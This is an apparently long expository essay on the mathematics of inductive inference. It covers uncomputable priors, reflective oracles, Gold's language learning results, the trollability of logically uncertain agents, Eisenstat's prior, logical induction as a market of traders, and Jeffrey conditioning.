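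A mixture of all limit-computable measures gives the halting stream positive probability without needing a tape, because the stream is itself limit-computable. Normalizing M already yields a prior that is only limit-computable, so Sterkenburg asks why its defenders would not prefer this larger mixture.

The larger mixture is not itself limit-computable, because it learns every limit-computable stream. Given answers to the halting problem, Putnam's construction turns any limit-computable prior into a limit-computable stream that the prior never learns. Sterkenburg notes that the problem recurs at every higher level of this kind. The mixture also gives probability zero to a box that outputs the correct answers about which programs halt on every input, because those answers are not limit-computable.

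Allowing for a single oracle takes less computational power. Suppose an agent gives 99% of its prior to normalized M and 1% to the halting stream. This prior is still limit-computable, and if the box keeps answering correctly, the agent's credence in the oracle hypothesis tends to 1. We can add any list of limit-computable measures that a single program can approximate, but no such list contains every limit-computable measure, so the prior will always omit some other box.

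Dai had earlier proposed weighting each object, computable or not, by the length of its shortest description in a formal set theory. This prior can accommodate halting oracles, but not a device that decides every statement of set theory, because by Tarski's theorem the theory can't define its own truths. *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* extends this argument to priors based on second-order logic. One commenter objects that a device able to answer every question about the universe, including questions about its own answers, would be contradictory and so deserves probability zero. The post's author replies that the device only has to decide statements of the logic.

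The post also uses a version of Berry's paradox. Given any prior on the whole numbers, let x be the smallest number whose probability is below some tiny threshold. This definition is a short description of x, so a prior that favours short descriptions should give x a higher probability. A commenter objects that the definition doesn't provide a way to compute x. The author replies that uncomputable physics might allow someone to build a device that finds x.

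Both arguments assume that a good prior should leave room for anything we can describe. If they are right, no formal prior meets that standard, so failing it is a weak reason to reject the universal prior in particular. They do show that choosing a formal prior means deciding which possibilities to exclude, and that no amount of data will correct that choice.

### Reflective oracles

Another agent can also be an uncomputable source. AIXI's hypotheses are environments that a program can approximate from below, and an environment that contains a second AIXI is not among them. Two agents can't predict each other by simulation, because each simulation would have to contain another. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem about repeated games requires a "grain of truth", meaning that each player's prior gives positive probability to the strategies that the others actually use. The known classes of strategies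 that met this requirement were narrow, such as strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that cooperate until a set time and defect forever once anyone has defected.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) constructs a much larger class using a reflective oracle. This oracle answers questions of the form "does machine T output a one with probability above p?", where T may toss coins and consult the same oracle. It must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

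The random answers prevent a contradiction. Suppose T asks the oracle whether T will output 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either definite answer would be false. If the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, T outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, the only case in which a random answer is allowed.

A reflective oracle is weaker than the aliens' box. Suppose T outputs a one if program n halts and otherwise runs forever. If n halts, the oracle must treat the probability of a one as 1. If n never halts, T has no output, and the oracle may assign the missing probability in any way, including all of it to a one. The oracle's answers about T therefore need not reveal whether n halts.

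Wyeth and colleagues' class contains every computable strategy, as well as optimal strategies for agents whose priors range over the class. An agent can therefore give positive probability to opponents that reason just as it does. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, so the strategies can be too. Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) had already found a limit-computable class for agents that use Thompson sampling, which draws a hypothesis at random from the posterior and acts on it for a while. In any computable game, even one whose rules the players don't know, the probability that such an agent's strategy is within a given margin of the best response tends to 1. Wyeth and colleagues add a solution for the ordinary Bayesian players in Kalai and Lehrer's original problem.

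These agents all have to use the same oracle, and their predictions about a machine that never answers depend on how that oracle happens to assign the missing probability. An opponent who owns one of Dai's boxes can also be outside the class. If the agent's predictions are limit-computable, the box lets the opponent use Putnam's construction and always make whichever of two moves the agent seems to consider less likely, so the agent never learns to predict this opponent. An opponent who tries this with the reflective oracle gets random answers when the agent's probability is exactly 1/2, so the agent can learn to expect a coin toss.

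### Gold's contrast

A learner's success can depend on what it knows about how its source presents the evidence. E. Mark Gold studied this in 1967 with a learner that sees examples of an unknown language. A language here is any set of strings, and a presentation lists all and only its members in some order, possibly with repetitions. As in Osherson, Stob and Weinstein's problem, the learner must eventually settle on a program that lists the language, but it need not know when it has succeeded (*Formal Learning Theory*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2002).

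If the learner knows that the presentation is primitive recursive, a single program can learn every r.e. language. Primitive recursive functions can be computed using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start, so they always finish, and a program can list them all. The learner can therefore use learning by enumeration. After each example, it finds the first function on the list that fits the examples so far and names a program that lists that function's outputs. It eventually settles on a function that generates the presentation, whose outputs are exactly the language.

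Every nonempty r.e. language has a presentation that meets this restriction. Given a program that lists the language, we can run it one step at a time, output each new member when it appears, and repeat a known member while we wait. The result is a primitive recursive presentation.

With arbitrary presentations, no learner, even an uncomputable one, can succeed on all r.e. languages. *Language Learnability in the Limit* states a stronger form of Gold's result, that no learner can identify every language in a class that contains all the finite languages and at least one infinite one. Suppose a learner could, and let a, b, c, ... be the members of the infinite language. A teacher repeats a until the learner names a program for the set containing only a. The teacher then alternates a and b until the learner names a program for the set containing just those two, then adds c, and so on.

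Each stage must end, because otherwise the learner would fail on a presentation of a finite language. The teacher therefore eventually presents every member of the infinite language, but the learner keeps naming finite languages and never settles. When the presentation is known to be primitive recursive, the learner can use the order and repetition of the examples as evidence about the rule that generates them. An arbitrary teacher can instead choose the examples in response to the learner's guesses.

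Random examples show that an uncomputable presentation is not itself the obstacle. *Learning from Random Text* reports that a learner that knows each language's probability distribution can identify every r.e. language with probability one. Suppose the string d would appear in one sixteenth of the examples if the language were infinite. Its absence from a thousand independent examples is then overwhelming evidence against the infinite language, even though d could appear arbitrarily late in a presentation of Gold's kind. But if the learner has to succeed for every possible distribution, the paper finds that the problem is again close to Gold's.

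## Conditioning on mathematical statements as they are proved

Mathematicians receive evidence much as Gold's learner does, as a list whose order depends on when someone finds each item. A new proof adds a theorem to the list and often changes their opinions about sentences that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Ideal Bayesian conditioning can't model this change, because conditioning on a theorem leaves an ideal Bayesian's beliefs as they were.

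### Logical omniscience

A coherent agent never gives a sentence more credence than any of its logical consequences. A coherent agent that is certain of the axioms of PA is therefore certain of every theorem, a property philosophers call logical omniscience. In 1903 Frank Cole announced that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is the product of 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. A coherent agent that was certain of the axioms would already have been certain of this.

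The statistician Cosma Shalizi argues in a blog post, *Bayesianism in Math* (2021), that a Bayesian agent "has no need to do math". The agent already gives every theorem probability 1, and conditioning on an event of probability 1 has no effect. If a conjecture or its negation is a theorem, the conjecture's probability is already 1 or 0. If neither is a theorem, its probability may lie in between, but conditioning on theorems cannot change it.

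Such an agent can still learn from experiments, and it can learn sentences that PA leaves undecided. *Inductive Coherence* (2016) cites Haim Gaifman's result that a coherent assignment of probabilities to sentences amounts to a measure on the complete, consistent extensions of the theory. Conditioning on an undecided sentence removes the extensions that contain its negation. But the agent must also be certain of every halting program's output, however long the program runs. No program can compute such credences, and Mercier and colleagues think this strengthens the usual objection that logical omniscience is unrealistic.

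### Completions of arithmetic as a null event

A computable agent must start out uncertain about some theorems. One might hope it could learn them all from a long enough list, as it can learn a computable data stream.

We can again encode sets of sentences as infinite sequences of bits, so that a prior over sentences is a measure on these sequences. A sequence is a completion of PA if it encodes a complete, consistent extension of PA. Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare proved in 1972 that the completions of PA are negligible, meaning that even a program with an endless supply of fair coin tosses has probability zero of producing one (Bienvenu and Porter 2014, *Deep Π⁰₁ Classes*). Such a program can sample from any computable measure, so every computable measure gives the set of completions probability zero.

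For computable measures, a short proof uses the fact that no program can separate the theorems of PA from the refutable sentences, whose negations are theorems. Suppose a program always halts and outputs "yes" on every theorem, "no" on every refutable sentence, and either answer on the rest. Let d be a program that runs it on the sentence "d outputs 1", then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if the answer is "no". PA can prove what d outputs, since a proof can follow the computation step by step. So if the answer is "yes", the sentence is refutable, and if the answer is "no", it is a theorem, which contradicts the assumption in both cases.

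If a computable prior gave the completions of PA positive probability, then by Lévy's theorem some finite record would raise the agent's credence that the sequence is a completion above 0.9. After that record, its credence would be above 0.9 in every theorem and below 0.1 in every refutable sentence. A program could then separate the theorems from the refutable sentences by computing these credences to within 0.1 and comparing them with 1/2.

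Bienvenu and Porter also prove a stronger result. Even for the universal prior M, the probability that the first n bits agree with any completion falls to zero at a rate that a program can bound.

Uncomputability alone doesn't explain why the completions of PA have probability zero. No program can print infinitely many strings that can't be compressed to half their length, but coin tosses produce such strings easily. Levin says in *Forbidden Information* that one can construct a theory that, like PA, has no consistent completion whose axioms a program can list, but that coin tosses complete 99% of the time. The tosses choose one axiom from each pair in a computable list. A computable prior can therefore give the completions of that theory probability 0.99.

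If a prior respects propositional logic, every theorem of PA is true exactly when the sequence of truth values is a completion of PA. A computable agent can give positive probability to each theorem, and to any finite set of them, but it must give probability zero to all of them being true together. Lévy's theorem guarantees convergence only for almost all sequences, so it doesn't guarantee that the agent's credences converge as it conditions on the theorems one by one. If they do converge, the limit might depend on the order of the proofs, just as the answer in the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox depends on how a region shrinks to the null event.

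### True theorems that mislead

The simplest fix is to require coherence only for propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". Such an agent is certain of B once it has learned A and "if A then B". Mercier and colleagues suggest this requirement as a possible middle ground between omniscience and ignoring logic. A program can check this condition with truth tables, though this may take exponential time.

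For example, a prior can toss a separate fair coin for each sentence that propositional logic can't split into parts. "Every x equals itself" and "every y equals itself" get separate coins, because propositional logic ignores their internal structure. Under this prior, an agent can gain information by conditioning on a theorem. If t is a theorem that can't be split, it has probability 1/2 until someone proves it, and conditioning on it then raises its probability to 1.

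Someone can manipulate this agent by choosing which theorems to show it. Let x be any other unsplittable sentence. Whenever t is a theorem, so is "if x then t". This rules out one of the four equally likely combinations, x true and t false, so the probability of x drops from 1/2 to 1/3. After k such theorems with different consequents, the probability of x is 1/(2ᵏ + 1), which is 1/1025 for k = 10. The agent has learned that x entails ten sentences that it considers doubtful. People reason similarly when they come to doubt the axiom of choice after learning that it lets us cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the same size (the Banach–Tarski paradox).

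If the agent then sees proofs of the ten consequents, its credence in x returns to 1/2. If it instead sees twenty theorems of the form "if not x then s", the odds on x rise to about a thousand to one.

Abram Demski showed that this problem is general, and called it trollability. The proof of the version below is mainly Scott Garrabrant's. It assumes that the prior is computable, respects propositional logic and gives every theorem of PA positive probability. The main step shows that for any sentence x with probability strictly between 0 and 1, some theorem t has probability below 0.7 given x. Otherwise every theorem would have probability at least 0.7 given x, and every refutable sentence at most 0.3, so a program could separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which no program can do.

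The troll finds such a t by searching the theorems, then shows the agent "if x then t". This update keeps all the probability of "not x", but only the part of x's probability in which t is also true. It therefore multiplies the odds on x by the probability of t given x, which is below 0.7. The new credences meet the same assumptions, so the troll can repeat the process, and twenty repetitions cut the odds more than a thousandfold. The troll can raise the odds again by using "not x" in place of x.

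For the swings to continue forever, x must be undecidable and the agent must never rule out x or its negation. A prior that gives positive probability to every sentence PA doesn't refute ensures that the agent never rules out either one. The troll can also make the agent nearly certain that a theorem is false for as long as nobody shows the agent the proof, so the problem matters even to someone who doesn't care about credences in undecidable sentences. An agent that chooses which proofs to look for could mislead itself in the same way.

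Demski's own theorem concerns an agent that conditions on "t is provable" instead of t, and accepts that whatever is provable is true. The troll targets the sentence "x is not refutable". It again picks a theorem t that the agent thinks may well be refutable, and shows the agent that "if x then t" is provable. If x is refutable, "if x then t" was bound to be provable, so the update removes nothing. If x is not refutable, then t can't be refutable, so the update removes every possibility in which t is refutable and x is not.

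### Eisenstat's prior

Sam Eisenstat found a computable prior that no choice of proofs can push around in this way, which Demski presents in *An Untrollable Mathematician*. It builds on a prior that Demski proposed in 2012, which samples sentences at random. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* describes that earlier prior as coherent and computably approximable. Eisenstat's version requires only propositional consistency, and treats the sampled sequence as a model of how the agent will receive its evidence:

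1. Choose a computable distribution μ that gives every sentence a positive probability.
2. Draw sentences from μ one after another, discarding any that contradict the earlier ones by propositional logic.
3. Let the probability of a sentence be the probability that it ever appears in this sequence.
4. When someone proves the n-th theorem, condition on the event that the n-th sentence in the sequence is that theorem.

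With probability 1, every sentence or its negation eventually appears in the sequence. The event "x appears in the sequence" is therefore almost decidable, so a program can compute its probability.

Suppose μ gives x and "not x" probability 0.01 each. As long as the proved theorems don't settle x by propositional logic, x and its negation each have at least a 1% chance of being the next sentence drawn. The agent's credence in x therefore stays between 0.01 and 0.99, regardless of which theorems it has seen or in what order.

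The troll's trick still has some effect. Once the agent has seen "if x then t", drawing "not t" before x would refute x, so the troll can increase the number of sentences that would refute x if drawn first. If the added sentences have total probability 0.08 under μ, the credence in x might fall to about 0.01/(0.01 + 0.01 + 0.08), or 0.1. But it can't fall below 0.01, because all the sentences that could refute x have total probability at most 0.99 under μ.

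The agent's credences also converge, even for sentences that PA never decides. For any sentence x, there is a finite set of sentences so large that the agent will almost certainly draw x or its negation before it draws anything outside the set. The sentences in the set have only finitely many possible combinations of truth values, so the agent eventually rules out all the combinations it ever will. After that, new theorems can hardly change its credence in x.

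The limit of the agent's credences depends only on which sentences are eventually proved, not on the order. If these include all the theorems of PA, the limit is a probability distribution over the completions of PA, even though the full set of theorems is a null event. No program can compute this limit, since it gives every theorem probability 1.

### What the bounds cost

The bounds protect only a few sentences well. Because the probabilities under μ sum to 1, at most a hundred sentences can have a probability of 0.01 or more. For any other sentence, the lower bound is below 1%, and for nearly all sentences it is so small that a troll can still cause huge swings, though only finitely many. One commenter on Eisenstat's prior pointed out that arithmetic contains infinite families of sentences that seem essentially alike, such as the instances of a proof by induction, so it is odd for a prior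 to protect only a few members of such a family.

The fixed distribution μ that prevents the troll from winning also prevents Eisenstat's agent from learning how its theorems are chosen. The agent expects every sentence to be settled eventually, so it is certain that it is not reading a list of the theorems of PA, even when it is. If x is undecidable, then even after a million theorems that include neither x nor its negation, the agent still gives each of the two at least a 1% chance of coming next. If it sees a thousand theorems that all count against x, it doesn't suspect that someone is selecting them.

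### Conditioning on what a speaker says

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* describes a "clever arguer" trying to sell you a box that may contain a diamond. The arguer must tell the truth but can leave things out. Suppose you start with even odds that the box contains a diamond, and it has ten independent signs, each favourable with probability 2/3 if there is a diamond and 1/3 if there isn't. The arguer mentions five favourable signs and says nothing about the others. If you condition on those five signs alone, the odds on a diamond become 32 to 1. But if you know that the arguer reports every favourable sign, you can infer that the other five are unfavourable, and the odds remain even.

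So when someone tells an agent X, the agent should condition on "this speaker told me X" as well as on X. An agent that did this with mathematical statements could learn to discount a troll's choice of theorems. To do so, it needs a range of hypotheses about how speakers choose what to say. Demski argued in 2020 that a computable agent can't have a rich enough range. The argument has three premises:

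- The agent's credences, both in mathematical sentences and in what the speaker will say, are computable and respect propositional logic.
- The agent believes that the speaker is honest, so it gives probability zero to the speaker saying something false.
- For every reasonably efficient program that an honest speaker might follow, the agent gives positive probability to the speaker following it forever.

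A speaker might follow a program that recites all the theorems of PA and nothing else. Such a program can be efficient, since it can repeat an old theorem while it searches for a new one. If the speaker follows this program, the agent eventually becomes more than 90% confident that the recitation will continue for any number of further statements. Since every theorem is recited at some point and the agent believes that the speaker is honest, its credence is now above 0.9 in every theorem and below 0.1 in every refutable sentence. A program could then separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which is impossible.

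The argument still works if the agent thinks the speaker has less than a 30% chance of ever saying something false. The agent's credence is then above 0.6 in each theorem and below 0.4 in each refutable sentence, which is enough to separate them.

Eisenstat's agent doesn't satisfy the last premise, since it gives probability zero to a speaker who recites only the theorems of PA.

In one of the two main objections, a commenter asked why the agent couldn't be confident that the speaker is reciting the theorems of PA while itself being mistaken about what those theorems are. Demski replied that Bayesian credences don't allow for this. If a hypothesis implies that the speaker will say T in a million years, the probability of that given the hypothesis is already 1, whether or not anyone has worked out the implication. Logical induction drops this requirement and does not update by conditioning.

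The other objection was that the problem comes from assuming that an agent can reason now about everything an endless process will ever output, and has little to do with honesty. On this view, the agent can't update perfectly on "Carol said X" because it can't have a perfect model of Carol. Demski answered that each premise on its own allows the agent to include a perfect model of Carol among its hypotheses. But he agreed that the agent may not be able to know why Carol said X if that depends on everything she will say later. He also conceded that, as research, the argument works better as a negative result about extending Eisenstat's prior to learn more.

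The second objection seems largely right. "The speaker will say T at some point" is a confirmable event, and a computable prior can give such events uncomputable probabilities. An agent that has credences only about what the speaker will say by a given time can include the reciter of PA in its prior. The problem arises when the agent also has a computable credence in T itself, because if the speaker is honest, that credence must be at least as high as the probability that the speaker will ever say T.

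### Truths that no program can list

All the evidence so far has consisted of theorems, which a program can list. The true sentences of arithmetic include these theorems, but no program can list all the true sentences. By Tarski's theorem, no formula of arithmetic even defines the set of code numbers of true sentences. Mercier and colleagues use this to show that no formula of arithmetic can define a prior that gives every true sentence of arithmetic probability 1. Limit-computable priors are definable in arithmetic, so none of them can give every true sentence probability 1.

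A natural condition on quantified sentences, due to Gaifman, leads to the same result. It requires the probability of "some number has property F" to be the limit, as n grows, of the probability that one of the numbers up to n has it. Mercier and colleagues prove that if a coherent prior gives the theorems of PA probability 1 and meets this condition, it gives every true sentence of arithmetic probability 1 and every false one probability 0. An agent with such a prior has nothing left to learn about arithmetic. For example, suppose every number passes some test that a program can run. PA proves this for each number separately, so "one of the numbers up to n fails" always has probability 0. By Gaifman's condition, "some number fails" then has probability 0. The same reasoning extends to sentences with more quantifiers.

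A computable agent can condition on any finite set of truths to which it gives positive probability, wherever they come from. The posterior is computable, so it still gives the completions of PA probability zero. A program can still list the theorems of PA with these truths added as axioms, so Gödel's theorem applies and some sentences remain undecided.

A single truth can still be very informative. "The first thousand binary digits of Ω are r", with the correct digits in place of r, is one sentence of arithmetic, and like the aliens' sheet, it settles which programs of up to a thousand bits halt. But learning this sentence doesn't make an agent that respects only propositional logic certain that program k never halts. The agent must also learn "if these are the digits, then program k never halts". PA proves this second sentence, but the proof may be enormously long.

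An agent could also try to identify unproved truths by generalizing from instances. After seeing a million numbers pass a test, it might become more confident that all numbers do. *New report* (2014), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), announced a theorem by Will Sawin and Demski about computable credences that converge to 1 on every true sentence of the form "every number passes this test". If such credences also have some plausible coherence properties, they must become arbitrarily low for some short true sentences with one more alternation of quantifiers.

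We can see why from sentences of the form "program n halts on every input". If such a sentence is false, program n runs forever on some input a. "Program n is still running on input a after every number of steps" is then a true sentence about all numbers, so the agent's credence in it tends to 1. If the limiting credences are coherent, the credence in "program n halts on every input" therefore tends to 0. If the credence in every true sentence of this form tended to a limit above 0.01, a program could guess that program n halts on every input whenever the current credence is above 0.005, and its guesses would converge to the right answer for every n. No program can do this, so some true sentence of this form has a limiting credence of at most 0.01. The same argument works for any other positive threshold.

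Eisenstat's agent avoids this result because its credence in a generalization that nobody ever proves can't converge to 1. However many instances the agent sees, its credence stays below 1 by at least the probability μ gives to the negation, which may be tiny.

It remains unclear where an agent could get an endless supply of truths that no program lists. Gödel thought mathematicians might provide one, because new axioms that don't follow from the old ones keep becoming evident. Levin argues that this can't work, whatever method they use. His argument uses mutual information, which is the number of bits saved by describing two objects together instead of separately. Apart from small errors, neither computation nor randomness can be expected to increase an object's mutual information with a given sequence. Levin proves that any completion of PA, restricted to statements of n bits, shares nearly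 n bits of information with the digits of a particular uncomputable number. He proposes the Independence Postulate, which implies that no physical process can create significant information about a specific mathematical sequence.

*Outliers, Dynamics, and the Independence Postulate* (2022) applies the postulate to the sequence that records which sentences of arithmetic are true. The postulate implies that even an entire mathematical library shares only negligible information with this sequence. This is plausible for a library of theorems, since a short program could eventually print them all from the axioms.

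The postulate is a claim about the physical world, and one of Dai's halting boxes would refute it. It also allows for some luck, since n fair coin tosses have a 2⁻ⁿ chance of matching n bits of such a sequence. Mathematicians could therefore guess a few true axioms that PA doesn't prove, but if Levin is right, they can't settle every question in arithmetic this way.

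## Logical induction and updates without a conditioning event

Eisenstat's prior lets an agent condition on proofs in any order, but the agent never learns patterns in the theorems it receives. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives a computable method that does learn such patterns. An agent using this method need not have coherent credences on any particular day, and it doesn't update them from one day to the next by conditioning.

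### Credences as market prices

Ordinary Dutch books are too easy to make against a reasoner with limited time. If an agent has credence 0.6 that a distant digit of π is a 7, a bookmaker who has computed the digit can win money from it. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore allow such losses and require only that no efficient trading program can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount.

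Each sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. The agent's credence in the sentence is the price at which it will buy or sell the share. A deductive process releases a few more theorems each day. A trader is a program that takes the day number n and outputs a strategy for responding to the agent's prices. A trader is efficient if it runs in time polynomial in n.

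Suppose the agent prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the deductive process releases the sentence on day 10, the trader has never risked more than $5, and it gains 50 cents a day from then on. A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody settles. Suppose PA proves "A or B" but proves neither A nor B. Ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents cost $5, but they are worth at least $10 once the deductive process has released "A or B".

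Each day, we value a trader's holdings under every assignment of truth values that is propositionally consistent with the theorems released so far. The trader exploits the agent if these values, taken over all days, are bounded below but not above. If no efficiently computable trader exploits the agent, its prices satisfy the logical induction criterion and the agent is a logical inductor.

A trader's orders must depend continuously on the prices. Without this rule, a trader could profit from some sentences at any price. For example, let x be the sentence "today's price of x is below 50 cents". The trader could buy x whenever its price is below 50 cents and sell it otherwise. A continuous strategy that buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 must make no trade at some price in between.

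### Setting prices that no trader can beat

Garrabrant and colleagues build a logical inductor by combining all efficient traders into a single trading firm and letting a market maker see the firm's strategy before setting the day's prices.

Suppose the market maker raises the price of every sentence the firm would buy and lowers the price of every sentence it would sell, keeping all prices between $0 and $1. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, some set of prices stays the same under this adjustment. At those prices, the firm buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost $0, so it can't gain no matter which sentences are true. A program can approximate these prices by trying lists of fractions one by one until it finds prices at which the firm gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n under every assignment of truth values. The firm's total gain always stays below $1.

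The firm finds all the efficient traders by pairing every program with every polynomial time limit. A program that exceeds its limit makes no trade that day. The firm runs copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, and so on, and scales down any trade that might overspend a copy's budget. The copy of trader k with budget b has weight 2^(−k−b) in the firm's orders and starts trading on day k. With these weights, the copies can lose at most $2 in total.

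Suppose some efficient trader exploited the agent. Its losses would be bounded, so one of its copies would have a budget large enough never to restrict it. That copy's profits would grow without bound, and so would the firm's, even after the weighting and the $2 of losses elsewhere in the firm. But the market maker keeps the firm's total gain below $1, so no efficient trader exploits the agent.

Each day's calculation is finite. The resulting prices are exact fractions, and all but finitely many of them are zero.

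### Incoherent prices with a coherent limit

A program can compute each day's prices, but they may be incoherent. On day 17, for example, "A and B" might cost 12 cents while B alone costs 1 cent.

The price of every sentence converges. If a price kept moving from below 40 cents to above 60 and back, a trader could buy low and sell high forever while holding at most one share at a time. For the same reason, a troll who chooses which theorems to release cannot make the agent's credences swing up and down like this forever.

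The limiting prices are coherent. They give every theorem probability 1, and for an agent that receives the theorems of PA, they form a probability distribution over the completions of PA. This does not contradict the fact that a computable prior must give those completions probability zero, because no program computes the limiting prices.

If the theory neither proves nor refutes a sentence, the sentence's limiting price lies strictly between $0 and $1. Suppose the price fell toward zero. A trader could buy one share when the price dropped below 50 cents, another when it dropped below 25 cents, and so on. It would risk at most $1 in total and collect an unlimited number of shares. Since the theory never refutes the sentence, each share might still be worth $1, so the trader would exploit the agent. For the same reason, an agent that sees more and more instances of a true but unprovable generalization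 never becomes certain of it.

Prices can also become accurate long before the proofs arrive. Suppose a program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input but takes longer and longer to finish, and PA can't prove in general that these are the only outputs. PA can still prove each instance with a proof that traces the computation to its end. On day n, the agent's price for "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" tends to $1, even if the proof is a billion days away. If the price were below 99 cents infinitely often, a trader could repeatedly buy a share, wait for the proof and gain at least a cent. The total price of the three possible outputs also approaches $1. If no efficient method can predict the digits of π, the agent's price for "the n-th digit is a 7" tends to 10 cents.

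### Conditioning on new axioms

We can compute the conditional price of A given B by dividing the price of "A and B" by the price of B. If "A and B" costs 30 cents and B costs 60, the price of A given B is 50 cents. Because the prices may be incoherent, Garrabrant and colleagues set the conditional price to $1 whenever the ratio would exceed 1 or B costs nothing.

"Logical Induction" proves that conditioning a logical inductor on one sentence gives a logical inductor for the theory with that sentence added. More generally, if we condition the prices on each day n on the first n sentences of an efficiently computable sequence, the resulting prices are a logical inductor for the theory with the whole sequence added. We can therefore turn an agent that knows only logic into a logical inductor for PA by conditioning it on PA's axioms.

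The proof converts any trader that exploits the conditional prices into one that exploits the original prices. In the example, the new trader buys one share of "A and B" for 30 cents and sells half a share of B, also for 30 cents. The trade costs nothing, and if B is false it has no effect. If B is true, the trader gains 50 cents when A is true and loses 50 cents when A is false, as if it had bought A at the conditional price.

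The theorem requires an efficiently computable sequence because the new trader has to write out the conjunction of the first n sentences efficiently on day n. If the sequence is only r.e., a program may take longer and longer to find each sentence. We can still run that program for n steps on day n and add whatever it has newly found, or a trivial sentence such as "A or not A" if it has found nothing new. This padded sequence is efficiently computable and gives the same theory, so the theorem applies, but the agent may have to wait a very long time for each of the original sentences.

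The proof also requires consistency, because the new trader divides by the price of the conjunction, which the rules for strategies allow only if that price stays above some positive amount. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that it does, on all but finitely many days, if a program can list the sentences and they are consistent with the theory. If the sentences contradict the theory, the theorem holds vacuously, because once the contradiction appears, no assignment of truth values fits the released sentences, so no trader can exploit any prices.

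The theorem does not apply if no program can list the sentences. A deductive process is a program, so the enlarged theory can't have a logical inductor in the usual sense. The price of the conjunction may also tend to zero, as happens in the limiting prices if the sentences are all the truths of arithmetic. If it did not, these limit-computable probabilities, conditioned on some finite list of truths, would separate the true sentences from the false ones. A formula of arithmetic could then define truth, which Tarski's theorem rules out.

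The theorem also doesn't cover an agent that conditions on a new coin toss every day. We can represent the tosses by sentences b₁, b₂, ... that the theory leaves open. The results of the first thousand tosses can be written as a single sentence, so the agent can condition on them. But the limiting prices can give positive probability to only countably many infinite streams, and a fair coin almost certainly produces some other stream. The limiting probability of the results so far then tends to zero as the tosses continue.

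The limiting prices still predict data well. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for some positive constant C, these prices give every finite record at least C times the probability that the universal prior M does. Like M's, the prices' total score is therefore at most a constant worse than any given computable predictor's. But the prices, like M's predictions, are only limit-computable.

### Why the daily price changes are not conditioning

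When the deductive process releases a theorem T, a logical inductor's market maker searches for new prices that take account of T, the traders' holdings and any trader that joins the firm that day. An agent can condition a logical inductor's prices on a sentence, but the market maker doesn't set each sentence's new price to its previous price given T. Prices can change even on a day with no new theorem.

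Some of these changes can't result from conditioning on anything. Conditioning never raises a probability of zero, but on any day the constructed agent gives all but finitely many sentences a price of zero, and it later gives many of them positive prices. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) that the update mechanism is "not very transparent", and hope for a more principled account of how each inference should change the probabilities.

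### Uncertain evidence

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey had already questioned conditioning because of how people learn from their senses. Wolfgang Schwarz describes the standard picture as one where an agent accepts its evidence with absolute certainty, so it must be perfectly sensitive to whether that evidence is true. Jeffrey considered someone who looks at a piece of cloth by candlelight. She might become 70% confident that the cloth is green without becoming certain of any proposition she could state.

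Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases. If an experience changes the probability of E to q, the new probability of H is

P(H | E) × q + P(H | not E) × (1 − q)

Suppose the woman thinks that the cloth is silk with probability 0.8 if it is green and 0.3 if it isn't. Her new credence that it is silk is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65. If q is 1, the rule reduces to ordinary conditioning.

Jeffrey's rule is rigid, meaning that it leaves the probabilities given E and given "not E" unchanged. Conditioning on E also leaves the probabilities given E unchanged. Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, argues that a non-rigid update is better when learning that E is true changes an agent's mind about what makes E true. Yablo generalizes Jeffrey's rule to allow for this.

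The order of two Jeffrey updates can matter. Suppose A and B each have probability 0.5, and they are both true or both false with probability 0.8. If one experience sets the probability of B to 0.6 and the next sets the probability of A to 0.6, B ends up at about 0.62, compared with 0.6 in the reverse order.

Judea Pearl's method of virtual evidence avoids this by describing an experience with a likelihood ratio instead of a final credence. If the look of the cloth is three times as likely when the cloth is green as when it isn't, the woman multiplies her odds on green by three. Two such updates give the same result in either order. We can represent any change in coherent credences as virtual evidence if we divide the possibilities finely enough and no credence rises from zero. But this doesn't explain why the agent should have made the change.

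### Radical probabilism

Abram Demski takes logical induction as support for Jeffrey's radical probabilism, the view that rational changes in belief need not come from learning anything with certainty. In the argument for conditioning, the bookmaker has to know what the agent might learn and how it plans to respond. The bookmaker can know this about an agent that plans to move to 2/3 after seeing three ones. But an agent that spends an afternoon thinking about a conjecture may have no list of propositions it might learn, and no plan for responding to each.

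A weaker requirement still applies, that an agent's credence today should equal its expectation of its credence tomorrow. Suppose an agent prices a share at 60 cents today but expects tomorrow's price to be 50 cents on average. A bookmaker sells the agent a share for 60 cents and agrees to buy it back at tomorrow's price. He also pays the agent 50 cents for a contract that pays him tomorrow's price. The two payments of tomorrow's price cancel, so he gains 10 cents. He can do this without knowing why the agent's price might change.

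Logical inductors learn to meet approximate versions of this requirement. Garrabrant and colleagues also show that they learn to trust their future prices. Roughly, the probability a logical inductor gives a sentence, conditional on the sentence's later price being above 95 cents, is at least about 95%, even if the current price is low. The exact theorem replaces the sharp cutoff at 95 cents with a condition that takes effect gradually as the price passes the cutoff. It therefore holds even for sentences about future prices, for which a sharp cutoff would fail. For example, if x is the sentence "the later price of x is below 50 cents", then a later price of 50 cents or more makes x false, so the probability of x given such a price should be close to zero.

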